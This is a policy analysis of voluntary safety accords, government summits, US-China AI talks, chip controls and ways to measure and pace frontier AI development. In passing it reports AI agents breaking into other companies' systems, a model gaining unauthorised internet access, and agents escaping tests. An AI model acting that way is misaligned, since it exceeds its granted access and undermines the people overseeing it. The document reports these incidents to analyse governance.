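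Amodei describes his own company's strategy, and his examples do not show which practices spread. The case of the evaluators is a better test because the dates are public. OpenAI promised within hours to match Anthropic's plan and partly did so within about two months. That fits Amodei's account, though OpenAI was also under pressure from the White House and the publicity about its escaped agents. The process is also likely to favor practices that rivals can copy without falling behind. Recruits may admire a company for slowing down, but a rival that also slows down gives up part of its lead.

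### An accord without penalties

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report in late September that the three companies planned to found a standards body by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to provide it failed to win enough support in the administration.

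The Standards Authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine a broker or expel it from the business because the law requires most brokers to belong, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. Of these features, the plan for AI so far includes only the industry's role. The Authority's enforcement powers are undecided, and no law would require a developer to join. Without the missing features, it would be more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, than like FINRA.

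On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's AI company and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) refers to it as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it independently. A committee of independent board members should receive everyone's reports and make sure problems are fixed.

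The accord contains no penalties and originally had no dates. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord also does not limit the pace of development, so a company could comply fully while training its next model as fast as its chips allow.

*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the pact, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments. Neither is usually counted among the leading developers, so their absence does little to weaken a pact about internal controls. It would matter more for a pact on the pace of development, because both have enough computing power to gain on the leaders while they slowed down.

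The administration then pressed for details. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government's new AI task force had told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On December 3, after meeting with the companies, the White House published deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee.

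These dates make the accord easier to check, but Anthropic and OpenAI need to do little to meet them because they had outside evaluators before anyone set a deadline for hiring them. The December deadline is a better test of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 pointed out that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls must monitor. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time but give it almost nothing to audit.

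### What the companies gave up

Promises to publish or hire are less convincing than decisions that slow a company down relative to its rivals. The two leading companies made several such decisions in 2026.

| Decision | Cost | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (training by reward), August | Two weeks | Its agents had broken into other companies' systems |
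| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, September 20 to October 1 | Under two weeks | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A release planned for October | The model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining its next model, November | At least six weeks | The company's own decision, without an incident |

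OpenAI described its September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and Reuters reported that the company had shelved a model. These decisions set OpenAI back, but most companies would stop for a while after losing control of an experiment or building a model that behaved badly. OpenAI might have made them without any agreement and regardless of what its rivals did. They show that the company will accept some delay for safety, but they are weak evidence of cooperation.

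Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a response to its own troubles. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company also held back full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is half the lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, since a company can keep improving its existing models while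 it waits.

Anthropic had gone public that month, so the delay was also a small test of the claim that pressure from the stock market prevents companies from slowing down. Its shares were up about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement. Many things could have moved the price that morning, but investors at least did not rush to sell.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei himself proposed legislation requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculated that if six generations of models remain before humans lose control, six 14-day waits would gain 84 days, which he called absurdly little. He also objected that Anthropic would make the longer wait only if its competitors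 did too.

Häggström's figure is generous, as he acknowledges, because it assumes that progress stops during each wait. The company would keep using its older models, and METR found that AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast as they otherwise would. Suppose that a new model would raise the pace from 2 times the unaided rate to 2.5 times. During a 14-day wait, the company would make 28 days' worth of unaided progress instead of 35, and could make up the missing 7 in about three days once it used the new model. Waiting 14 days per generation would therefore delay progress by about 17 days in total over six generations, while waiting 90 days would delay it by about 18 days per generation. The short wait is more useful for examining a model before relying on it than for slowing progress.

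The companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released its new top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month, about a month later than planned. By December, the four leaders who had endorsed a slower pace in September had not announced any joint limits.

### Two ways to read the record

| Arrangement | Depth | Members | Compliance | Cost of leaving |
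|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Low | 7, later 16 | Average score of 52 percent for public disclosure | Embarrassment |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Low | 4, later 6 | Hard to see from outside | Loss of shared warnings |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Moderate on paper | 16, later 20 | Frameworks from 12 of 20 by spring 2025 | Embarrassment |
| White House accord, 2026 | Low, though rising | 6 | First deadlines on December 31 | Embarrassment and friction with the administration |

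On a hopeful reading, the companies are doing what successful regimes did. They began with vague promises, learned which ones could be checked, and are now adding dates and auditors. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing, "This is a start". The accord has six members rather than twenty, but in Downs's study of environmental treaties, agreements that began with fewer members and stricter terms achieved more than those that let almost everyone in. The accord's terms are not yet strict. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have joined all four arrangements, so they have dealt with one another repeatedly.

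Leaving may also be getting legally riskier. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and has done so when companies broke public promises about privacy. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the AI task force and attended the meeting on December 3. It would be almost impossible to show in court that a company broke a promise to "work toward" better safety, but a court could recognize a failure to hire an auditor by a promised date. If the agency were willing to act, each new deadline would add to the legal risk of backing out. But that risk also gives lawyers a reason to insist on words like "aim".

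The less hopeful reading is that the companies are writing lenient rules for themselves to avoid stricter ones. Zuckerberg drafted the accord that Meta then signed. The planned Standards Authority would let three developers help choose who certifies their auditors. Rules can also protect the leaders from smaller competitors. If a proper audit costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. A slowdown that keeps companies in their current positions benefits whichever one is ahead. Karpf, who thought Anthropic was ahead, noted that it had just had two profitable quarters in a row.

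The government's handling of smaller companies adds to the suspicion. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that officials had discussed the federal review of frontier models with the largest companies, while smaller developers complained that they could not see the rules. Policy groups asked the president to publish the voluntary framework in a *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Developers that don't know the terms of the review cannot prepare for it as well as companies that discussed it with officials.

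Still, the accord does not yet keep anyone out of the market, because it binds only its signatories. It could become a barrier if a law later required everyone to do what the six already do, or if large customers refused to buy from outsiders. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues for building federal rules on existing voluntary commitments, which could produce either result. On state law, however, Amodei's November essay argues that federal rules should be a floor that states may exceed in most areas, which would be an odd request from a company that mainly wanted protection from strict rules.

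The two readings are partly compatible. Reactor operators founded INPO partly to protect themselves from regulators, and it still helped make their plants safer. A company's motives matter less than whether its promises ever make it do something it would rather not do.

### What would tell the readings apart

Meeting the December deadline will be only weak evidence that the companies' promises are becoming serious, because a company that mainly wants to look responsible would also hire an auditor. Suppose the promises are equally likely to be becoming serious or to be mainly for show, and the probability that all six companies hire auditors on time is 95 percent in the first case and 85 percent in the second. Seeing all six do so should then raise the probability that the promises are becoming serious only from 50 to 53 percent.

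A much better sign would be a company delaying a profitable model because an outside auditor objected, when its own staff were ready to go ahead. If the chance of seeing this within a year is 30 percent on the hopeful reading and 5 percent on the other, seeing it once should raise the probability of the hopeful reading from 50 percent to 86 percent. A year without it should lower that probability only to 42 percent, because even on the hopeful reading, auditors may find nothing serious or companies may fix problems early. None of the decisions of 2026 clearly qualifies. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 after its own tests, and Anthropic postponed its training run on its own initiative.

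The response to a missed deadline also matters. If one of the six companies has no auditor in January, the others or the task force could say so publicly. Silence would suggest that the members value the accord more as publicity than as a restraint on one another.

The auditors' reports will be informative even if they are heavily redacted. A truly independent auditor will sometimes report that a company failed or withheld something the auditor needed. A year of reports from six companies without any serious criticism would be hard to believe after the incidents of 2026.

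The terms of the Standards Authority will be the best evidence for or against the charge that the rules protect incumbents. The Authority could scale its fees to revenue, publish its rules, and give smaller developers and people from outside the industry enough votes to block the founders, or it could let the three founders decide who certifies auditors and price smaller companies out. The companies' lobbying will also be evidence, especially if they ask Congress to make their current practices law and bar states from requiring more.

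The waiting period directly tests whether one company's restraint leads another to follow. If OpenAI or Google adopts a 14-day wait and Anthropic then moves to 30, each will have given up something because the other did. If Anthropic is still waiting alone at the end of 2027, it will face the same pressure that led it to drop its promise to pause.

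## Judging cooperation among governments

A government can bind every developer in its territory and ask other governments to do the same, which no group of companies can do. So far governments have agreed to much less. They have held a series of AI summits, built a network of testing institutes, discussed military AI in two forums, and reopened talks between the United States and China.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

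Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and also praised AI's enormous promise. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same pairing of risk and opportunity in texts from the United Nations and other bodies. The pairing makes such declarations easy to sign and hard to break, because a government that loses interest in the risks can stress the opportunities instead.

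| Summit | Who backed the main statement | Notable absences | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among the leading AI powers | Dangers of the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | United States, Britain | Access, sustainability, investment |
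| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | None among the leading AI powers | Development and wider access |

Governments committed to less as the AI summits grew, so counting signatures overstates progress. The ministers in Seoul came closest to a promise that outsiders could check when they said they would work on proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, and nobody faced consequences for the omission.

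The two countries that refused to sign in Paris gave nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and attacked heavy regulation. The British government complained that the statement did too little on national security and how global governance would work in practice. Critics suspected that Britain mainly wanted to stay close to Washington.

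The United States signed again in New Delhi, but it did not return to the Bletchley agenda. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States also declined to back the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that grew out of Bletchley, though it had backed the first a year earlier.

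### The testing institutes

Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing advanced models around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of such institutes and piloted a joint test on one of Meta's models. China was not a member. Werbach (2025) notes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that China set up a counterpart the following year.

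The institutes' aims then narrowed. Werbach writes that under President Trump they shifted their focus to cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), where a failure could threaten national security. They dropped questions such as bias and misinformation. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network removed "safety" from its name.

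The work continued under the new names. Members ran joint tests of models in several languages and of AI agents during 2025. The American and British institutes both examined OpenAI's products. The American one found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Of everything governments have tried, joint testing of AI models looks most like cooperation that sustains itself. It survived a change of government in Washington that ended American support for much else, and each test produces methods that make the next one easier. But the surviving work may be closer to harmony than to cooperation, since each government wants to know, for its own protection, what the models can do. And because most of the leading companies are American, if the United States left, the other members would lose more than it would.

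The institutes are also small. Chatham House, a research institute in London, points out that Britain committed £100 million to its institute over two years, while the largest data center companies were expected to invest $527 billion in 2026. Regulators mostly depend on what companies report about themselves or choose to show, so a company could weaken the network even if no government left it.

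### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a "blueprint", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

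The texts had become more specific in the meantime. The call to action mostly said that military AI was important and that governments should use it responsibly. The document in Spain called for clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and some exchange of information about national oversight. None of this was binding, but Reuters reported that some countries were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies.

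The regime may therefore have fallen from 61 countries to 35 because it decayed, or because it asked for more and kept only the countries willing to give it. Even the second explanation is not very encouraging, because the countries with the most advanced military AI were among those that stayed out. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries move fast.

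China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons. Two months later, China affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in a meeting with the United States. It therefore probably objected to some other part of the blueprint, or to the forum.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, began in 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. The parties work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles. They later gave their group of experts until the end of 2026, twelve years after the talks began, to work out the elements of a possible legal instrument, which the governments would still have to negotiate.

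Supporters of a treaty have turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions on weapons are not binding. In December 2023, the Assembly passed a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. A committee vote in November 2025 was 156 to 5, but this time the United States switched sides and, like Russia, voted no. A treaty backed by 156 countries could still create a norm, as the ban on land mines did without the largest military powers, but it would not limit the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons.

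### Washington and Beijing in 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start them. The two delegations issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. No second round followed before Biden left office.

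In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments reported this only in their accounts of the meeting, although Werbach describes it as a signed agreement. The affirmation came with no inspections or penalties.

The statement was also close to harmony. Neither government is known to have planned to let a computer launch its missiles, and each had good reasons of its own not to. The statement may still have had some value, because each side could be a little more confident that the other felt the same way. Outsiders can't confirm compliance, because they can't tell from looking at a missile silo how far an officer relies on a machine's warning.

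### The agreement of September 2026

By September 2026, AI agents had broken out of several companies' tests, and the US and Chinese governments had resumed talks on AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), the talks took place within the two countries' regular trade negotiations, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called these talks the first, presumably meaning the first under the trade negotiations or under Trump.

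At the end of the visit, both sides announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working groups as an attempt to build stability that did not depend only on the two leaders getting along.

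The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term, which Trump prefers. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The difference may be only stylistic, or it may mean that the two governments disagree about what the subject covers.

Neither side defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear how serious an incident had to be for the channel to be used, or what each side would tell the other. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. If the service had been Chinese, it would have been unclear whether Washington had to warn Beijing, whether it had to do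 so within an hour or after OpenAI had finished its investigation, and what Beijing should have done with the warning.

玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that the negotiators had run out of time and left specific questions for November. The account listed what it thought they should settle, including shared risk grades, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one. The last item would make the agreement much deeper, because it would penalize governments for not reporting.

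American officials set limits on the dialogue from the start. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Kratsios insisting that it must not "drift toward global governance", and reports that the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman offered further talks with the United States but argued for a global system with the UN at its center. During the visit, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

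### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November session ever took place. On November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the two sides had talked "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). A week later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date. On November 24, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the session as planned for that month. The governments may have counted the technical contacts, or the leaders' own meeting, as the promised session.

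Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, had hoped for more. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he wanted to use the APEC summit in Shenzhen to work on the warning channel and compare the two countries' rules for testing large models.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that it was good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

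The pledge goes further than the nuclear statement of 2024, since it also covers conventional weapons and cyberattacks. How much it restricts the two governments depends on the words "major" and "involved", which it doesn't define. If only an invasion counts as "major", the pledge rules out almost nothing that either army would do. A human can be "involved" by pressing a button each time a computer recommends an attack. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

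The pledge could still become more demanding even if its wording stays the same. Today, waiting for a human decision puts an army at little disadvantage in most operations. If AI systems come to fight much faster than people can think, an army that keeps the pledge will react more slowly than one that doesn't, and the temptation to break it will grow. Keeping the pledge would then require real cooperation rather than harmony, with no inspections to support it.

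| Arrangement | Depth | Members | Compliance | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Low and falling | 28 countries, later more than 80 | Seoul thresholds never appeared | Brief embarrassment |
| Testing institutes | Low to moderate | 9 countries and the EU at the start; not China | Joint tests continued after the aims changed | Loss of shared methods and results |
| REAIM | Low, though rising | About 60, then 61, then 35 | Hard to see from outside | Almost none |
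| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No binding rule | Most military powers | Nothing yet to comply with | Loss of a chance to block or shape a treaty |
| US-China channel and dialogue | Low until they define an incident | 2 | November session unclear | Loss of warnings; damage to wider relations |
| US-China pledges on human control | Low today | 2 | Almost impossible to check | Alarm on the other side |

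An agreement about frontier AI needs only the United States and China as members, because almost all of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The agreements in the last two rows therefore matter more than their shallow terms suggest. But the damage done by leaving, which should discourage a government from doing it, could instead become a reason to leave. China suspended several military channels with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and broke off nuclear talks in July 2024 over arms sales to the island. Both times, Beijing cut off communication to show anger. If it treats the AI channel the same way, the channel will close when a misunderstanding is most likely.

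### How rivalry and cooperation can grow together

The United States announced tighter chip controls on November 16 and agreed to "minimum guardrails" with China on November 19. These decisions need not conflict, because two governments can compete harder over who leads in AI while also having more reason to cooperate to prevent a disaster that neither wants.

The incident channel, for example, is more valuable when relations are worse. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that an AI system from one country breaks into an important system in the other. If relations are calm, there is a 10 percent chance that the victim mistakes the break-in for a deliberate attack and retaliates, which does 1,000 units of harm to the two countries. A quick warning through the channel halves that chance, preventing an average of 5 units of harm a year. If relations are tense and the chance of a mistake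 is 30 percent, the channel prevents an average of 15.

That gain depends on the victim believing the warning. If, in the tense case, the victim believes only one warning in three, the saving falls back to 5. The victim may doubt a warning because a government that had just launched a cyberattack would also say that its AI had escaped. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow, but argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond. Without these criteria, a government could still mistake an accident for an attack.

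The government sending a warning also has reason to hesitate, because the warning tells a rival that one of the sender's models escaped and perhaps how. If a break-in has happened, a believed warning avoids an expected loss of 150 in the tense case but only 50 in the calm case. A government that counts admitting the failure as a loss of 100 would therefore send a warning only in the tense case. The two sides would then get little practice using the channel before a crisis. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust could hinder even those.

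Bessent made a similar case for separating the two. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he wanted the US and China to show that they could combine competition with responsible leadership. He later said that the pledge on military AI had nothing to do with competition.

Cooperation can plausibly grow alongside rivalry when governments are trying to prevent accidents, but this is much less plausible for weapons. Werbach lists finding unknown software flaws, manipulating people and disrupting enemy AI among the dangers that both governments fear. Each is also useful to an army or an intelligence agency, and Werbach doubts that either country will give up its own ability to do these things. Fear of the same event can lead rivals to cooperate, but cooperation stalls when one side wants to keep a capability that threatens the other.

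Chatham House thinks binding agreements are nearly impossible for now. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot let outsiders inspect confidential models and training. Durable rules may come only after a crisis.

The argument about the United States is weaker than it first appears. Washington can regulate American companies without an agreement, but it cannot regulate Chinese ones, and limits on Chinese companies are the main thing an agreement would give it. The present administration's dislike of regulation better explains the American position, and an election could change that. China's objection is more durable, but it rules out only some kinds of inspection. Inspectors could count chips in known data centers without seeing a model's weights.

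The summer of 2026 was a small test of the claim about crises. Two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, the two governments agreed on a way to talk about such incidents but not on any limits to prevent them. A larger crisis might produce more, but this one moved them toward the least demanding kind of cooperation.

### Chip controls as bargaining power

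The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips in other countries' data centers. A rule addressing this took effect on November 19, 2026, the day the leaders met. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China may still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under license.

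Bessent defended the controls as part of keeping America's lead, which he called the best defense against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The controls do seem to hurt Chinese developers. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to rented American chips. Supporters can argue that China will make concessions on AI only if the United States has something China badly wants.

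Events in 2025 give this argument some support. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April and allowed them again in July, and the commerce secretary linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese rare earth magnets. That autumn, Washington suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to many Chinese subsidiaries, and Beijing suspended sweeping new controls on rare earths. Governments can evidently trade export controls for concessions, but in both cases the United States gained relief from China's own export controls, not a promise about AI.

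The Chinese government sees the restrictions as part of an effort to exclude it. When the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine other countries in November, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in a field that belongs to all humanity, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). The objection has a serious strategic basis, because a country that is being held back has reason to suspect that a proposed safety limit has the same purpose. It also has reason to build its own chips, and once it does, the controls lose their effect.

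Some American officials have drawn a different conclusion from the same danger. Werbach describes a view within the Trump administration that the United States gains more influence when the world, including Chinese firms, relies on American chips, and that withholding them uses up that influence.

Suppose China has 100 units of computing power, 60 of them on American chips. While sales continue, Washington can threaten to take away those 60. If Washington then imposes controls, suppose China is left with 20 units on American chips and expands its own production to 50, for a total of 70. Washington can now threaten to take away only 20, but it can offer to restore the 40 it took away. If China's own production later reaches 100, that offer would also be worth much less.

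Bessent's remarks suggest that this may have begun. According to AsiaOne, he said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were many years behind. If he is right about how far behind they are, the controls will remain valuable for some time. The low orders also mean that threatening to stop H200 sales would put little pressure on China.

An offer to lift controls is useful only if Washington is willing to make it. Bessent presented the controls and the pledge on military AI as separate matters, so the United States apparently did not use one to obtain the other. Congress could make a trade harder by writing controls into law, since a president cannot easily trade those away. In early December it was considering stricter controls in the annual defense bill, as The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter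 AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The exchange would also favor China, which could break a promise about safety as soon as the chips arrived, and the United States could not get them back.

The new rule did not stop the leaders from meeting or agreeing on two statements, so chip controls do not make all cooperation impossible. But the statements required little trust, because neither government had to rely on the other's restraint. The events of November are very weak evidence of whether China would accept inspectors or a limit on training while the controls remain.

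### What caused the changes

The clearest cause in this record is the American election of 2024. Within about a year of taking office, the new administration refused to sign the Paris statement, switched its vote on autonomous weapons at the UN, withheld support from the safety report and declined to endorse the REAIM document. These forums had different subjects, members and levels of ambition, so the American reversal in all four points to a change in the United States rather than to four agreements weakening separately at the same time. By the test used for Genoa, the agreements of 2023 would have failed under these circumstances even when they were new.

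China signed at Bletchley and The Hague, did not sign either Seoul document, signed in Paris and New Delhi, and did not sign in Spain. It may prefer broad statements about development to specific ones about safety or weapons, particularly when American allies write them. Nothing in this pattern suggests that earlier cooperation made China less willing to cooperate.

War has affected cooperation on AI weapons more than other cooperation on AI. Russia already opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. But armies learned from the war how useful drones with some autonomy could be, so they would now lose more by giving them up.

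Cooperation itself changed the summits, because each host could set the agenda and success brought in more governments that wanted access to AI more than they feared losing control of it. The share of attention given to extreme risks would probably have shrunk even without the American election, though by less. This is a mild case of an agreement undermining its original purpose as its membership grows. Cooperation among the testing institutes instead sustained itself, as a smaller group with a technical job built up methods and contacts that its members kept using.

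The revival of talks between Washington and Beijing owes little to the 2024 Geneva meeting. Different officials led the new talks, under a different American president, after two years in which AI models had become far more dangerous. The idea of human control may have carried over, since the two governments applied it to nuclear weapons in 2024 and to major military operations in 2026. Informal contacts also continued in between, including meetings where American and Chinese scientists discussed extreme risks.

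Trade probably did more. The two governments held their 2026 dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, and Bessent, who deals with China mainly on economic issues, led the American side. This put AI on the agenda of officials who were already meeting. It also tied the dialogue to a trade truce that expires in January 2027. Trump and Xi have agreed to maintain the truce and are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If they fall out over tariffs or rare earths, the AI talks could stop even if nothing had gone wrong in them.

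## Designing agreements that last

By December 2026, neither the companies nor the governments had agreed to limit how fast anyone develops AI. Negotiators who wanted such a limit would have to decide what to restrict, how to check compliance, who must join, what to offer those who are behind, and how to change the terms later. A poor choice on any of these could give members a reason to leave that they did not have when they signed.

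### What to limit

Amodei ranks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI as the easiest agreement to reach with China. Both governments already want to prevent these uses, so they would give up little. But the ban would leave the race as it is, and it would be hard to enforce once people could download a capable model and remove its safeguards.

Testing before release is harder to agree on. Huamani and Chan report that Amodei wants a global standards body, if possible, to test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Such tests could catch a dangerous product, but models can also pose risks before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a company could use an unreleased model for months to build its successors.

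A speed limit on AI that improves itself would address that problem, but Amodei ranks it as harder still. He compares it to Cold War treaties that limited the possible destruction by capping missiles but left each country its deterrent. The comparison is too optimistic. Stafford and Trager (2022) point out in *The IAEA Solution* that once a country can destroy its enemy, the ability to do so again adds little, while each advance in AI tends to bring new abilities. A country that cheated on a speed limit could therefore gain much more than one that hid a few missiles.

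Pacing the whole field is the most ambitious option and the least clearly defined. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what it means and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define it as moderating when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level.

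Testing is probably the best place to start, provided it covers the models companies use internally as well as those they sell. It gives outsiders practice in examining models and makes the parties agree on what counts as dangerous. A speed limit on AI development would need both, and a ban on a few uses would do much less to prepare the parties for such a limit.

### Choosing a measure

To limit the speed of AI progress, negotiators need a way to measure it. Earlier rules often used training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, because inspectors can count chips. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

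Training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Better methods have contributed more to recent progress than extra compute. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because trailing developers might soon train dangerous models on unmonitored clusters. A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limiting a company's total supply would slow the company down even though the amount used to train any one model reveals little about its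 capabilities.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss instead. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Developers would commit to common loss limits and not go below one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought this was much better than using compute alone, because companies seem to be speeding up largely by using their chips more efficiently.

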